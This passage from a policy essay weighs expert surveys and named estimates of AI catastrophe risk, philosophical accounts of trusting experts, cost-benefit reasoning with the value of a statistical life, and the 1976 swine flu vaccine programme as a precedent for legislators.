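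| Saeri and colleagues' panel, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | Mean 21.5% by 2030, for dangerous capabilities alone |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Median 62% by 2050 |

A severe cyberattack on the financial system could cost $100 billion without killing anybody. Saeri's panel would count it as a catastrophe, but it would fall far short of the roughly 800 million deaths required by LEAP's mass-death question.

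Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the two panels. LEAP's experts gave a 25 percent chance that the smaller disaster in the last row, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by 62 percent gives roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031. Saeri's panel gave a higher figure, 21.5 percent, to a single kind of risk with an earlier deadline and a much higher threshold for deaths. Part of the gap may arise because Saeri's experts could also count damage to institutions, and because averages usually exceed medians on questions like these. Even so, the two panels probably disagree about the next five years.

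Expert surveys are also vulnerable to framing, selection and anchoring (the pull of any number that respondents have just seen), according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Even careful surveyors can misreport what they asked. LEAP once presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panellists would later say that progress had been rapid. The team corrected the report after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

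### Experts and the public

Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI in general. In LEAP's spring survey, 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. O'Donovan's team at University College London found a similar gap using 4,260 responses from a survey of AI researchers around the world in June and July 2024. Nine percent of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an official survey.

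Yet the median expert in LEAP gave a 62 percent chance of an accident or attack that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the median member of the public gave 35 percent. Constituents who tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned about human survival may therefore think that even a small chance of disaster is too much, rather than expect one to happen.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk. More named malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) or misinformation (9 percent). They present this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term dangers. But the question allowed only one answer, like the Ipsos question about national problems. A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Some of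 the answers about malicious use may also have concerned weapons. The 3 percent figure reflects what researchers thought of first in 2024, and a legislator can learn little from it about how dangerous they thought AI was.

Experts and the public agree more closely on what government should do. O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a Pew Research Center survey, which included 1,013 AI experts, both groups wanted more regulation, although the experts were more optimistic about the technology.

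### Named positions in late 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning a plan for getting AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams, so the estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Still, it is more than five times the LEAP experts' figure for 2050, even though it concerns a worse disaster and an earlier deadline.

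Other specialists took similar positions that month. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

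Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay. They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow. In their view the most neglected defence is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, and they want to reform institutions to strengthen it.

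Hubinger doesn't flatly contradict Kapoor and colleagues. They could accept that a superintelligent system would be dangerous, and he could accept that AI won't reshape the economy within a few years. They probably differ most on whether institutions would have time to notice and correct a failure. Resilience is very useful if institutions would have that time, but much less so if an AI system could do irreversible damage within days.

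Wider lists of named estimates are less useful because the people on them may not mean the same thing by doom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which gives this warning about its own list, includes figures from under 0.01 percent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety. Reports can make the meaning even less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated a 25 percent chance of extinction. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper that advocates halting the race to superintelligence, quotes Amodei as predicting a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a disaster that leaves most people alive.

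### Facts, forecasts or values?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines whether more evidence could settle these disputes. It draws on transcripts of episodes from 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which often interviews AI researchers and executives. The study used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, which could be current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions or values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved.

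Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40 percent of the root disagreements and forecasts for 26 percent. Current facts accounted for 19 percent, about half their share of the premises, and values for 11 percent. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology similarly. But LeCun expects abilities to grow gradually and well-behaved AI systems to help contain dangerous ones, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a system that rewrites itself, and that an extinction-level failure allows no second attempt.

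The podcast's guests are well-known speakers who may not represent the field, and the arguments people give in an interview may not be the reasons they hold their views. The method of extracting arguments seems reasonably reliable, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments. An earlier project, in which concerned experts and sceptical forecasters worked together for months, also traced their disagreement to differences in forecasts and causal models. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, and the two groups hardly converged.

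Research could therefore narrow the dispute, but perhaps too slowly to help legislators decide on a particular bill. The most useful evidence would show whether AI systems become harder to control as they become more capable, and whether people can catch their failures in time. Even with that evidence, two experts who agree on a 2 percent chance of disaster may still disagree about how many years of medical progress to give up to avoid it.

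### Do they agree on what to do?

Most of these surveys measured how likely experts think a disaster is, not whether they support outside testing or a duty to report dangerous incidents, so the evidence that experts agree on such measures is indirect.

Saeri and colleagues come closest to measuring it. Their experts largely agreed that governance bodies (such as governments, regulators and standards bodies) and developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible for dealing with nearly all of the 24 risks. They thought users and the general public were the most vulnerable. They also expected "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to cut the chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe from 21.5 to about 12 percent. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts undefined, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The estimates therefore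 don't show that the experts support the testing bill, since some may have been thinking of better cybersecurity instead.

Security specialists also seem uneasy about current policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security professionals, including retired flag officers and former under secretaries. Most considered the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The survey had 111 participants, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. In a larger survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, most of the 350 experts thought AI governance was failing.

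Slowing AI down would require a greater sacrifice, and opinion on it appears to be divided. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks only for help in developing the tools to slow down, in case that becomes necessary. People can support that request even if they disagree about whether to slow down.

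Experts with quite different estimates of the danger could still agree on cheaper measures, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a testing rule would remove 1 percent of the danger. At the LEAP experts' 2 percent chance that a tenth of humanity dies, about 820 million people, the rule would save 164,000 lives on average (0.02 × 820 million × 0.01). At a 10 percent chance that everybody dies, it would save about 8 million. Experts at either estimate should accept the rule if its costs are modest. At a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it would save about 82 lives, so the experts with the lowest estimates could reasonably object to the cost, as could those who think the tests would catch nothing. Delaying every new model for several years would cost far more than testing, and the gap between 2 and 10 percent might well be decisive for that decision.

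Incident reporting probably appeals to the widest range of experts, because it produces the evidence they lack. Hubinger's side would learn how often control fails, and Kapoor and colleagues would learn where society needs to be more resilient. Outside testing has some support inside the industry too. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access at the level of its own employees, according to *Who Can Say No?*

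### Who pays the experts?

Experts who work for AI companies may take on their employer's views, or people with certain views may choose certain employers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the University College London survey, 25 percent of industry researchers thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20 percent of the British public. Academics agreed with the public and were even more likely to insist that companies get the creators' permission. The difference between industry researchers and the public is small, but the question directly affects the companies' costs.

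A company can gain by denying danger, since it may avoid rules and delays. It can also gain by warning of danger, since saying that a product could end civilisation makes it sound powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more. A legislator therefore can't tell from an expert's employer which way the expert's estimate is likely to be wrong.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that insiders' warnings were "a marketing stunt". In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers often soften their language in public but express fear in private. Someone who resigns to issue a warning is less likely to be serving the company's interests, although resigning doesn't make the estimate accurate. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence also carries some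 weight, because it is hard to see how it would help to sell anything.

Independent surveys also have sponsors, and their organisers have points of view. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the group behind the 2023 survey concentrates on existential risk, an emphasis they openly criticise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the survey of security professionals. In all three cases the headline result suits the outlook of the organisers or their backers. Choosing the question is enough to produce this, even if nobody distorts the answers. A bank funded the Saeri study and reviewed its design. Some of the study's panellists may also work for organisations with an interest in AI policy. The core team reported no competing interests and collected the answers anonymously, which makes it harder for panellists to use the study to promote themselves or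 an employer.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they share sources and colleagues. Ten people from the same company who each estimate a 10 percent risk may all be relying on the same argument. The Delphi method, which shows participants what the others think, has a milder version of this problem. But excluding everyone connected to the AI companies would be a poor remedy, because it would remove most of the people who have worked directly on the newest systems.

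## When is a legislator justified in relying on experts?

A member of Congress who asks five structural engineers whether a bridge is safe will probably get the same answer from all of them. On AI, the member will hear several answers and can't choose between them by checking the reasoning, because that requires expertise the member lacks. Thomas and Buckmaster note in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide from the Australian parliament, that policymakers depend more and more on experts where public risks are serious, while people question expert claims more than ever.

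Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) named the novice/2-expert problem, in which a novice must decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, but a novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to do this. Goldman argues that a novice's trust need not be blind. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was there and how well each one sees.

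Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, a substantial body of them, and can use them to answer new questions. Someone can have a reputation for expertise without meeting this definition. The people who build frontier models are clearly experts on how to build them. It is much less clear that anyone is an expert on how AI might kill a large part of humanity, since nobody can yet check which beliefs about that are true. When Congress consults AI experts about catastrophe, it may therefore be relying on people who have only a reputation for expertise on that subject.

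### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman suggests that a novice judging between rival experts consider their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores them. That is some evidence for trusting the first, although a polished speaker can seem better informed than a clumsy one who knows more. A committee would therefore learn more by having Evan Hubinger and Sayash Kapoor question each other than by hearing them on different days. The Reuters Institute (2026), in a paper on how journalists should use experts, likewise argues that democracy needs adversarial exchanges rather than quiet consensus. On AI, though, both sides can answer most objections, because their deepest disagreements concern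 systems that nobody has built yet.

Counting the experts on each side helps only if they reached their views separately. Suppose two experts are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the novice starts with no view. If they independently reach the same answer, the chance that it is right rises to about 84 percent (0.49 ÷ 0.58). If the second simply repeats the first, the chance stays at 70 percent, even if a thousand more people repeat it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle, that such followers add no evidence, does not hold in general. One reason to doubt it is that people often choose whom to follow with some care, so a large following can itself be evidence. Surveys of AI researchers, who share many sources and colleagues, probably fall between full independence and pure repetition.

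Credentials don't help a legislator choose between experts who disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. Yann LeCun, who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely, shared the Turing Award in computing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn of it. They won it for their work on neural networks, which takes different skills from forecasting disasters. Knowing experts' interests doesn't help much either, because working for an AI company could push an expert's estimate up or down.

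Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Someone who can't follow the astronomy behind a predicted eclipse can still check whether it happens on time. Forecasts of AI progress can be checked in the same way, and AI specialists have done better on them than superforecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, show that track records can prove little about rare disasters. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good except that he never gives any event less than a 1 percent chance. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the perfect forecaster ahead, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A track record can therefore identify someone who is regularly wrong about next year's AI models,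 but it can't show whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or one in a million.

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives lay people a more manageable task, finding out whether trustworthy experts agree. They can rank people by their training and by whether they do research in the relevant field, then discount those who have conflicts of interest or a history of dishonesty, avoid peer review, or keep repeating a claim without answering its critics. If the remaining experts agree, lay people have good reason to accept their conclusion without understanding the science. Anderson argues that people of ordinary education can apply these criteria to global warming, her test case.

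AI is a harder case, partly because machine learning, security and forecasting could each count as the relevant field. The criteria would still exclude some voices on both sides, such as commentators who have done no AI research and keep making an argument long after it has been answered. The remaining experts disagree about the probability of extinction, so the member has no good reason to adopt any one expert's figure. They come closer to agreeing that governments should take responsibility for the danger, so deferring to them on that point is easier to justify.

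Some philosophers object that novices lack the expertise to apply such tests well. For instance, judging whether a scientist has really answered a critic usually requires some knowledge of the subject. This is a strong objection if the goal is to identify the right expert with certainty. But members of Congress have staff, hearings and several months, and they only need to do better than choosing experts by party or by who contacted them most recently.

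### Does knowing better give a right to decide?

Even if a legislator finds the most reliable expert, it does not follow that the expert's view should become law. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund calls this inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique of his position, sets out the argument he opposes: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he rejects the step from knowing to ruling. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applies this to the suggestion that economists should have more votes because they know more. Reasonable citizens could doubt that economists decide better,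 and he thinks that possibility alone makes it unjustified to expect everyone to accept economists' rule on that ground.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied that a majority bosses people too. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund responds that bosses can be legitimate and that "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. He thinks majority rule has one because it does not formally and permanently subject some people to the rule of others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) point out that this defence suits direct democracy better than representative democracy. A member of the House votes on laws that bind several hundred thousand constituents who have no vote on them. Still, those constituents elected the member and can remove the member within two years, which they cannot do with a computer scientist.

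Whether the objection applies to the testing bill therefore depends on who has the power to decide. A member who follows specialists' advice has not given them authority over anyone, because the member still casts the vote and answers for it. A statute that let a panel of specialists decide alone which AI models may go on sale would raise Estlund's question of what makes them the boss. Congress could answer it reasonably well by having elected officials appoint the panel, limiting its term and keeping the power to overrule it, but would have no good answer if AI companies chose the panel.

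In the philosopher Thomas Christiano's proposed division of labour, citizens have "the task of defining the aims the society is to pursue", while legislators devise and carry out the means (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting*, 2017). Legislators can then ask experts which means will work. A delegate who accepts constituents' instructions on the aim of the testing bill, but not on its clauses, already works this way.

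Christiano's proposal is attractive for technical subjects, but in elections voters choose a person or party with both aims and means, not aims alone. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a blog critical of the idea, notes that Christiano himself doubts whether voters know enough to choose between a free-trade and a protectionist candidate. People also can't sensibly settle on an aim before they know what they would have to give up for it. A constituent who wants AI to be safe may want it less after learning that the only effective means would delay a cancer drug.

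### How much evidence is enough?

Experts can't always limit themselves to questions of means, either. The philosopher Heather Douglas attributes this to inductive risk, the risk of acting on a mistaken scientific conclusion. Evidence seldom proves a conclusion outright, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and a sensible answer depends partly on what would happen if they were wrong. Richard Rudner made this argument about science in general in 1953, and Douglas traced it through research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists in that research had trouble classifying some slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as harmless may leave people exposed to a poison. Pathologists can't determine which mistake is worse by studying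 the slides longer.

Testers of frontier AI models have to make the same kind of choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies submit 100 models, two of which could help a terrorist make a pathogen. With a low cut-off for danger, the testers catch both but also hold back 20 harmless models. With a high one, they catch one and hold back two harmless models. The low cut-off is better if stopping one more dangerous model is worth 18 needless delays. Biologists and computer scientists can estimate how many models fall on each side of a cut-off, but they can't work out from their training alone how many delays are worth accepting to stop a dangerous model.

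One traditional reply is that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A committee can ask testers for their results at several cut-offs and then choose one in public. That would help, but testers make dozens of smaller judgments before they have any probability to report, such as how long to keep trying to get a dangerous answer out of a model. Congress can't vote on each of these, but it can state in the law which way testers should lean when in doubt and require them to explain how they did so.

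Arguments about the burden of proof depend on the same value judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want to restrict AI, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who fears a disaster may answer that companies should first have to justify exposing everybody to the risk. More data about AI cannot settle this disagreement, and constituents are as entitled to an opinion on it as researchers are.

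### What a small probability can justify

Economists have a standard way to combine experts' estimates with the public's values. A measure against a catastrophe that would kill everyone is worth having only if its cost is no more than

*p* × *r* × *N* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance of the catastrophe over a decade, *r* is the share of that risk the measure removes, *N* is the population and *v* is the value of a statistical life. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of a particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies estimate *v* mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic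 Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year.

Take a population of 333 million and a measure that removes a tenth of the risk:

| Chance of the catastrophe over a decade | Most the measure can be worth | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.7 trillion | $14,200 |
| 0.1% | $473 billion | $1,420 |
| 0.001% | $4.7 billion | $14.20 |
| One in a million | $473 million | $1.42 |

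A testing office that costs $40 million a year, or $400 million over the decade, passes in every row. A measure that costs $300 billion, perhaps because it holds back many products, passes in the top two rows and fails in the bottom two, so a member voting on it has to decide whom to believe.

The same formula also gives the lowest risk at which a measure is worthwhile, which is its cost divided by *r* × *N* × *v*. For tests that cost $1 billion a year for ten years and remove a tenth of the danger, this is about 0.002 percent over the decade, or 1 in 47,000. The member then needs to judge only whether the risk is above that level. Even if the disaster that LEAP's median expert gave a 2 percent chance of happening by 2050 killed only a tenth of Americans, each American would face a risk of roughly 0.08 percent a decade, about 40 times the break-even level.

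Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a country should spend in total, given that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway, values a life at about $10 million and ignores future generations. In his main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that possible reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. With a 0.5 percent risk it is 8.3 percent, and most of the combinations he tries justify at least 1 percent. The best level falls to little or nothing when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

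The results are this large because agencies already place a high value on lives. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, which is more than the average GDP per person of about $85,000. The weakest part of the calculation is how much risk the money removes. Nobody has measured this, and Jones tries a range of assumptions, in which spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99 percent of the removable risk.

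One claim in this literature warrants caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on LeCun's low estimate. The paper assigns LeCun a probability of 0.01, or 1 percent, for each of two scenarios, whereas others report his estimate as below 0.01 percent. The finding also assumes that the 10 percent buys complete safety, which no real measure can offer.

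### When the probability is a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor think legislators should not put forecasters' probabilities of extinction from AI into any formula. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable history or theory, so forecasters rely on judgment. Multiplying a guess by billions of lives can seem to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do good on balance even if the danger is negligible.

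One reader of the essay commented that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also asserts, that they would increase the danger. This seems right, because a member who votes against the testing bill on the grounds that the estimates are unreliable is still acting as though the risk were below the break-even level. The essay's practical advice still holds, however, since outside tests that also caught ordinary security flaws would be useful even if extinction were impossible.

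A measure may also create risks. Strict rules could push development towards less careful companies or countries, or delay AI tools that defend against attacks. In such cases *r* is smaller than it looks and may be negative. Removing a tenth of a 0.1 percent risk saves 33,300 American lives on average over a decade. If the same measure caused 3,330 deaths a year by delaying medical treatments, it would cancel that benefit. Tests that take a few weeks are unlikely to do this much harm, but a ban of several years might.

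The value of a statistical life is uncertain too, and officials choose how to calculate it. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the subject and returned to its earlier method. The figure also comes from small risks, where people accept slightly lower pay for slightly more safety, so officials can't simply apply it to large ones. Few families of four could afford the $56,800 that the 1 percent row in the table implies they would pay.

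### How much would citizens agree to pay?

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that, by the standards its agencies already use, the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They propose spending less than $400 billion over a decade on measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect these measures to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

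Since fewer than 9 billion people will be alive, a catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people. The measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and the whole benefit arrives after ten years. Discounted by 7 percent a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, and about 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

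Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend no more on preventing catastrophes than roughly what citizens are willing to pay. Longtermists, who focus on humanity's distant future, sometimes argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley say that a government acting on this view might raise taxes steeply, cut Social Security and medical care, and pay scientists not to work on technologies that carry even tiny risks. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable" because the government would lose most citizens' support and could not keep the policy going. Citizens may still choose to pay something for the distant future. If Americans were willing to contribute $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

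The 0.1-point reduction is a judgment, which the paper defends by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the world and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. The underlying risk estimates come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10 percent. Many experts would put it lower. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the total, which would pay for itself if it cut each American's risk of death by about two in a million.

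A more serious difficulty is that willingness to pay depends on what people know and how much they have thought about the subject. Few citizens have considered how much to spend to prevent an AI catastrophe, so any limit officials infer from wages in dangerous jobs is only a rough guess at what citizens would accept. Shulman and Thornley partly allow for this, since they encourage longtermists to persuade people to pay more. Some critics also think the method undervalues survival even by ordinary moral standards, because many people who are not longtermists would consider the end of humanity worse than the sum of the deaths. A measure can also pass the test while its costs fall on a small group that never agreed to it, such as small companies that depend on freely available AI models.

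### Trustees for people who cannot vote yet

People who are not yet born have the most to lose from extinction or a permanent loss of control, and they have no vote. In *Representing Future Generations*, Dennis Thompson (2010) uses the term "presentism" for democracies' tendency to favour the living, and argues that conventional theories of democracy don't deal with it adequately. He proposes "democratic trusteeship" instead, in which the present generation should act as trustees of the democratic process so that future citizens will still have competent control over their collective decisions.

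This duty is narrower than the one Burke claimed. A legislator who decides what future people would want may be attributing his or her own preferences to constituents who can't object. Thompson's trustee protects future people's ability to decide for themselves, which requires much less guesswork. This gives a legislator a reason to oppose any AI release that could kill everyone, and any law that would give AI systems powers later citizens could not take back.

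The principle doesn't settle how much living people should give up for this purpose, and both sides of some disputes can appeal to it. Supporters of the testing bill may say that a runaway AI system would end self-government, while opponents may say that future voters would struggle to control a powerful licensing agency. Future citizens can't remove a trustee who fails them, so someone alive now has to judge the trustee's performance. The testing bill probably doesn't need the appeal to future people if most of its benefit goes to people already alive. The appeal matters more for decisions that would help present voters but harm their descendants.

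### The claim of those who bear the risk

The strongest argument for following constituents is still consent. People whose lives are at stake have a claim to decide which risks others may impose on them, even if they know less than experts. If someone stores explosives in a cellar, the people next door can complain that nobody asked them, even if an engineer correctly calculates that the explosives will almost certainly never go off. A company that releases an AI system with a 0.001 percent chance of killing everyone causes an expected 3,330 American deaths, mostly among people who will get none of the profit.

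One household can't opt out of a catastrophe that would reach everyone, and if every person had a veto, no country could build a power station or a railway. Consent to a shared risk therefore has to be collective, and in a representative democracy it is largely up to the legislature to obtain it. Legislators can't treat voters' silence on AI as consent, because people who have never considered a risk haven't agreed to it.

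Constituents' claim to a say covers how much danger to accept, not how much danger there is. Believing that an AI disaster is impossible doesn't make it so, and consent based on a false estimate of the risk means little. The legislator still needs experts to estimate the risk, and needs to tell constituents honestly where those experts disagree. People who would bear the risk of delay also have a claim to a say. A patient waiting for a drug that an AI system might help discover can reasonably ask why other people's fears should decide the matter.

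One district cannot consent to a risk on behalf of everyone else. Suppose a member's constituents have heard the experts' estimates and still want an AI assistant sold now rather than after the one-year delay that testers recommend. If it endangered only them, the member would have a strong reason to respect their choice. But a dangerous AI system could kill people in other districts and countries, who have not accepted the risk and whose choices deserve the same respect.

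## What does pandemic preparedness show?

A pandemic, like a dangerous AI system, would cross district lines, and few voters think about one until it starts. Congress has often had to decide how much to do about a disease that might never spread. In 1976 it acted quickly on expert advice, and the pandemic never came. In 2005 it paid for preparations while most Americans were unworried. Even after COVID-19 had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, it did not fund a much larger plan.

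### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, and one recruit died after refusing hospital treatment and going on an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four cases, including his. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Up to 500 recruits had apparently caught swine flu, but investigators found no human spread outside the camp.

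Neustadt and Fineberg, in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reconstructed the government's response at the request of the cabinet secretary who inherited the programme. Most members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not discuss these figures at their meeting on 10 March 1976. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memo that described a pandemic as a "strong possibility". He offered four options, framing three of them to be rejected, and warned that vaccine makers needed a decision within two weeks. On 15 March his superior, David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote to the budget director that projections showed the virus would kill a million Americans that year.

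President Gerald Ford looked for dissent over the swine flu vaccine. On 24 March 1976 he asked a room of experts, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then offered to hear any doubts in private. One of the experts later regretted staying silent. Russell Alexander, an adviser who had asked at what point the government should store the vaccine instead of using it, was not invited.

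Both houses of Congress had approved the $135 million by 12 April, less than three weeks after Ford asked for it. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told the committees about the "strong possibility" and said he hoped to vaccinate 95 percent of the population. Neustadt and Fineberg write that legislators treated what he said as science.

Congress was more sceptical in June, when vaccine makers wanted the government to protect them from lawsuits. In early August, television showed the funerals of people who had fallen ill after an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. The CDC ruled out swine flu as the cause on 5 August. Five days later the House passed a liability law by three to one, although members had no copies of the bill to read and nobody in the world had reported a case of swine flu for six months.

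By the end of August, according to Gallup, 93 percent of Americans had heard of the programme and 53 percent intended to get a shot. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their shots, and nine states suspended vaccination. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day. Officials had expected such coincidental deaths but had not prepared the public for them, partly because they feared putting people off. In the autumn, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and sometimes fatal illness, among people who had received the vaccine. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million civilians.

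According to the CDC's figures, the risk of the syndrome after vaccination was about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans and the vaccine would have prevented half of those deaths. Even if the chance of a pandemic was 2 percent, the advisers' lowest estimate, vaccination would have saved 1,000 lives on average. Paying for the vaccine was therefore a reasonable decision in March, and using it might have been too.

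A better criticism is that Sencer combined two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg note that the two-week deadline applied only to making the vaccine, which required fertilised eggs. The government could have made it and waited for a second outbreak. Sencer's staff had rejected this because air travel could spread the virus faster than clinics could protect people. Leading sceptics replied that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months. The virus never returned, so nobody knows who was right, but Sencer's memo did not give Ford the option of making the vaccine and waiting.

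The refusal to state odds also left Ford with no reason to reconsider. In July he asked whether anything had changed, and Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists privately thought the odds were falling every week, but Cooper's answer didn't convey that. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI are unreliable, but even unreliable odds would have been useful to Ford.

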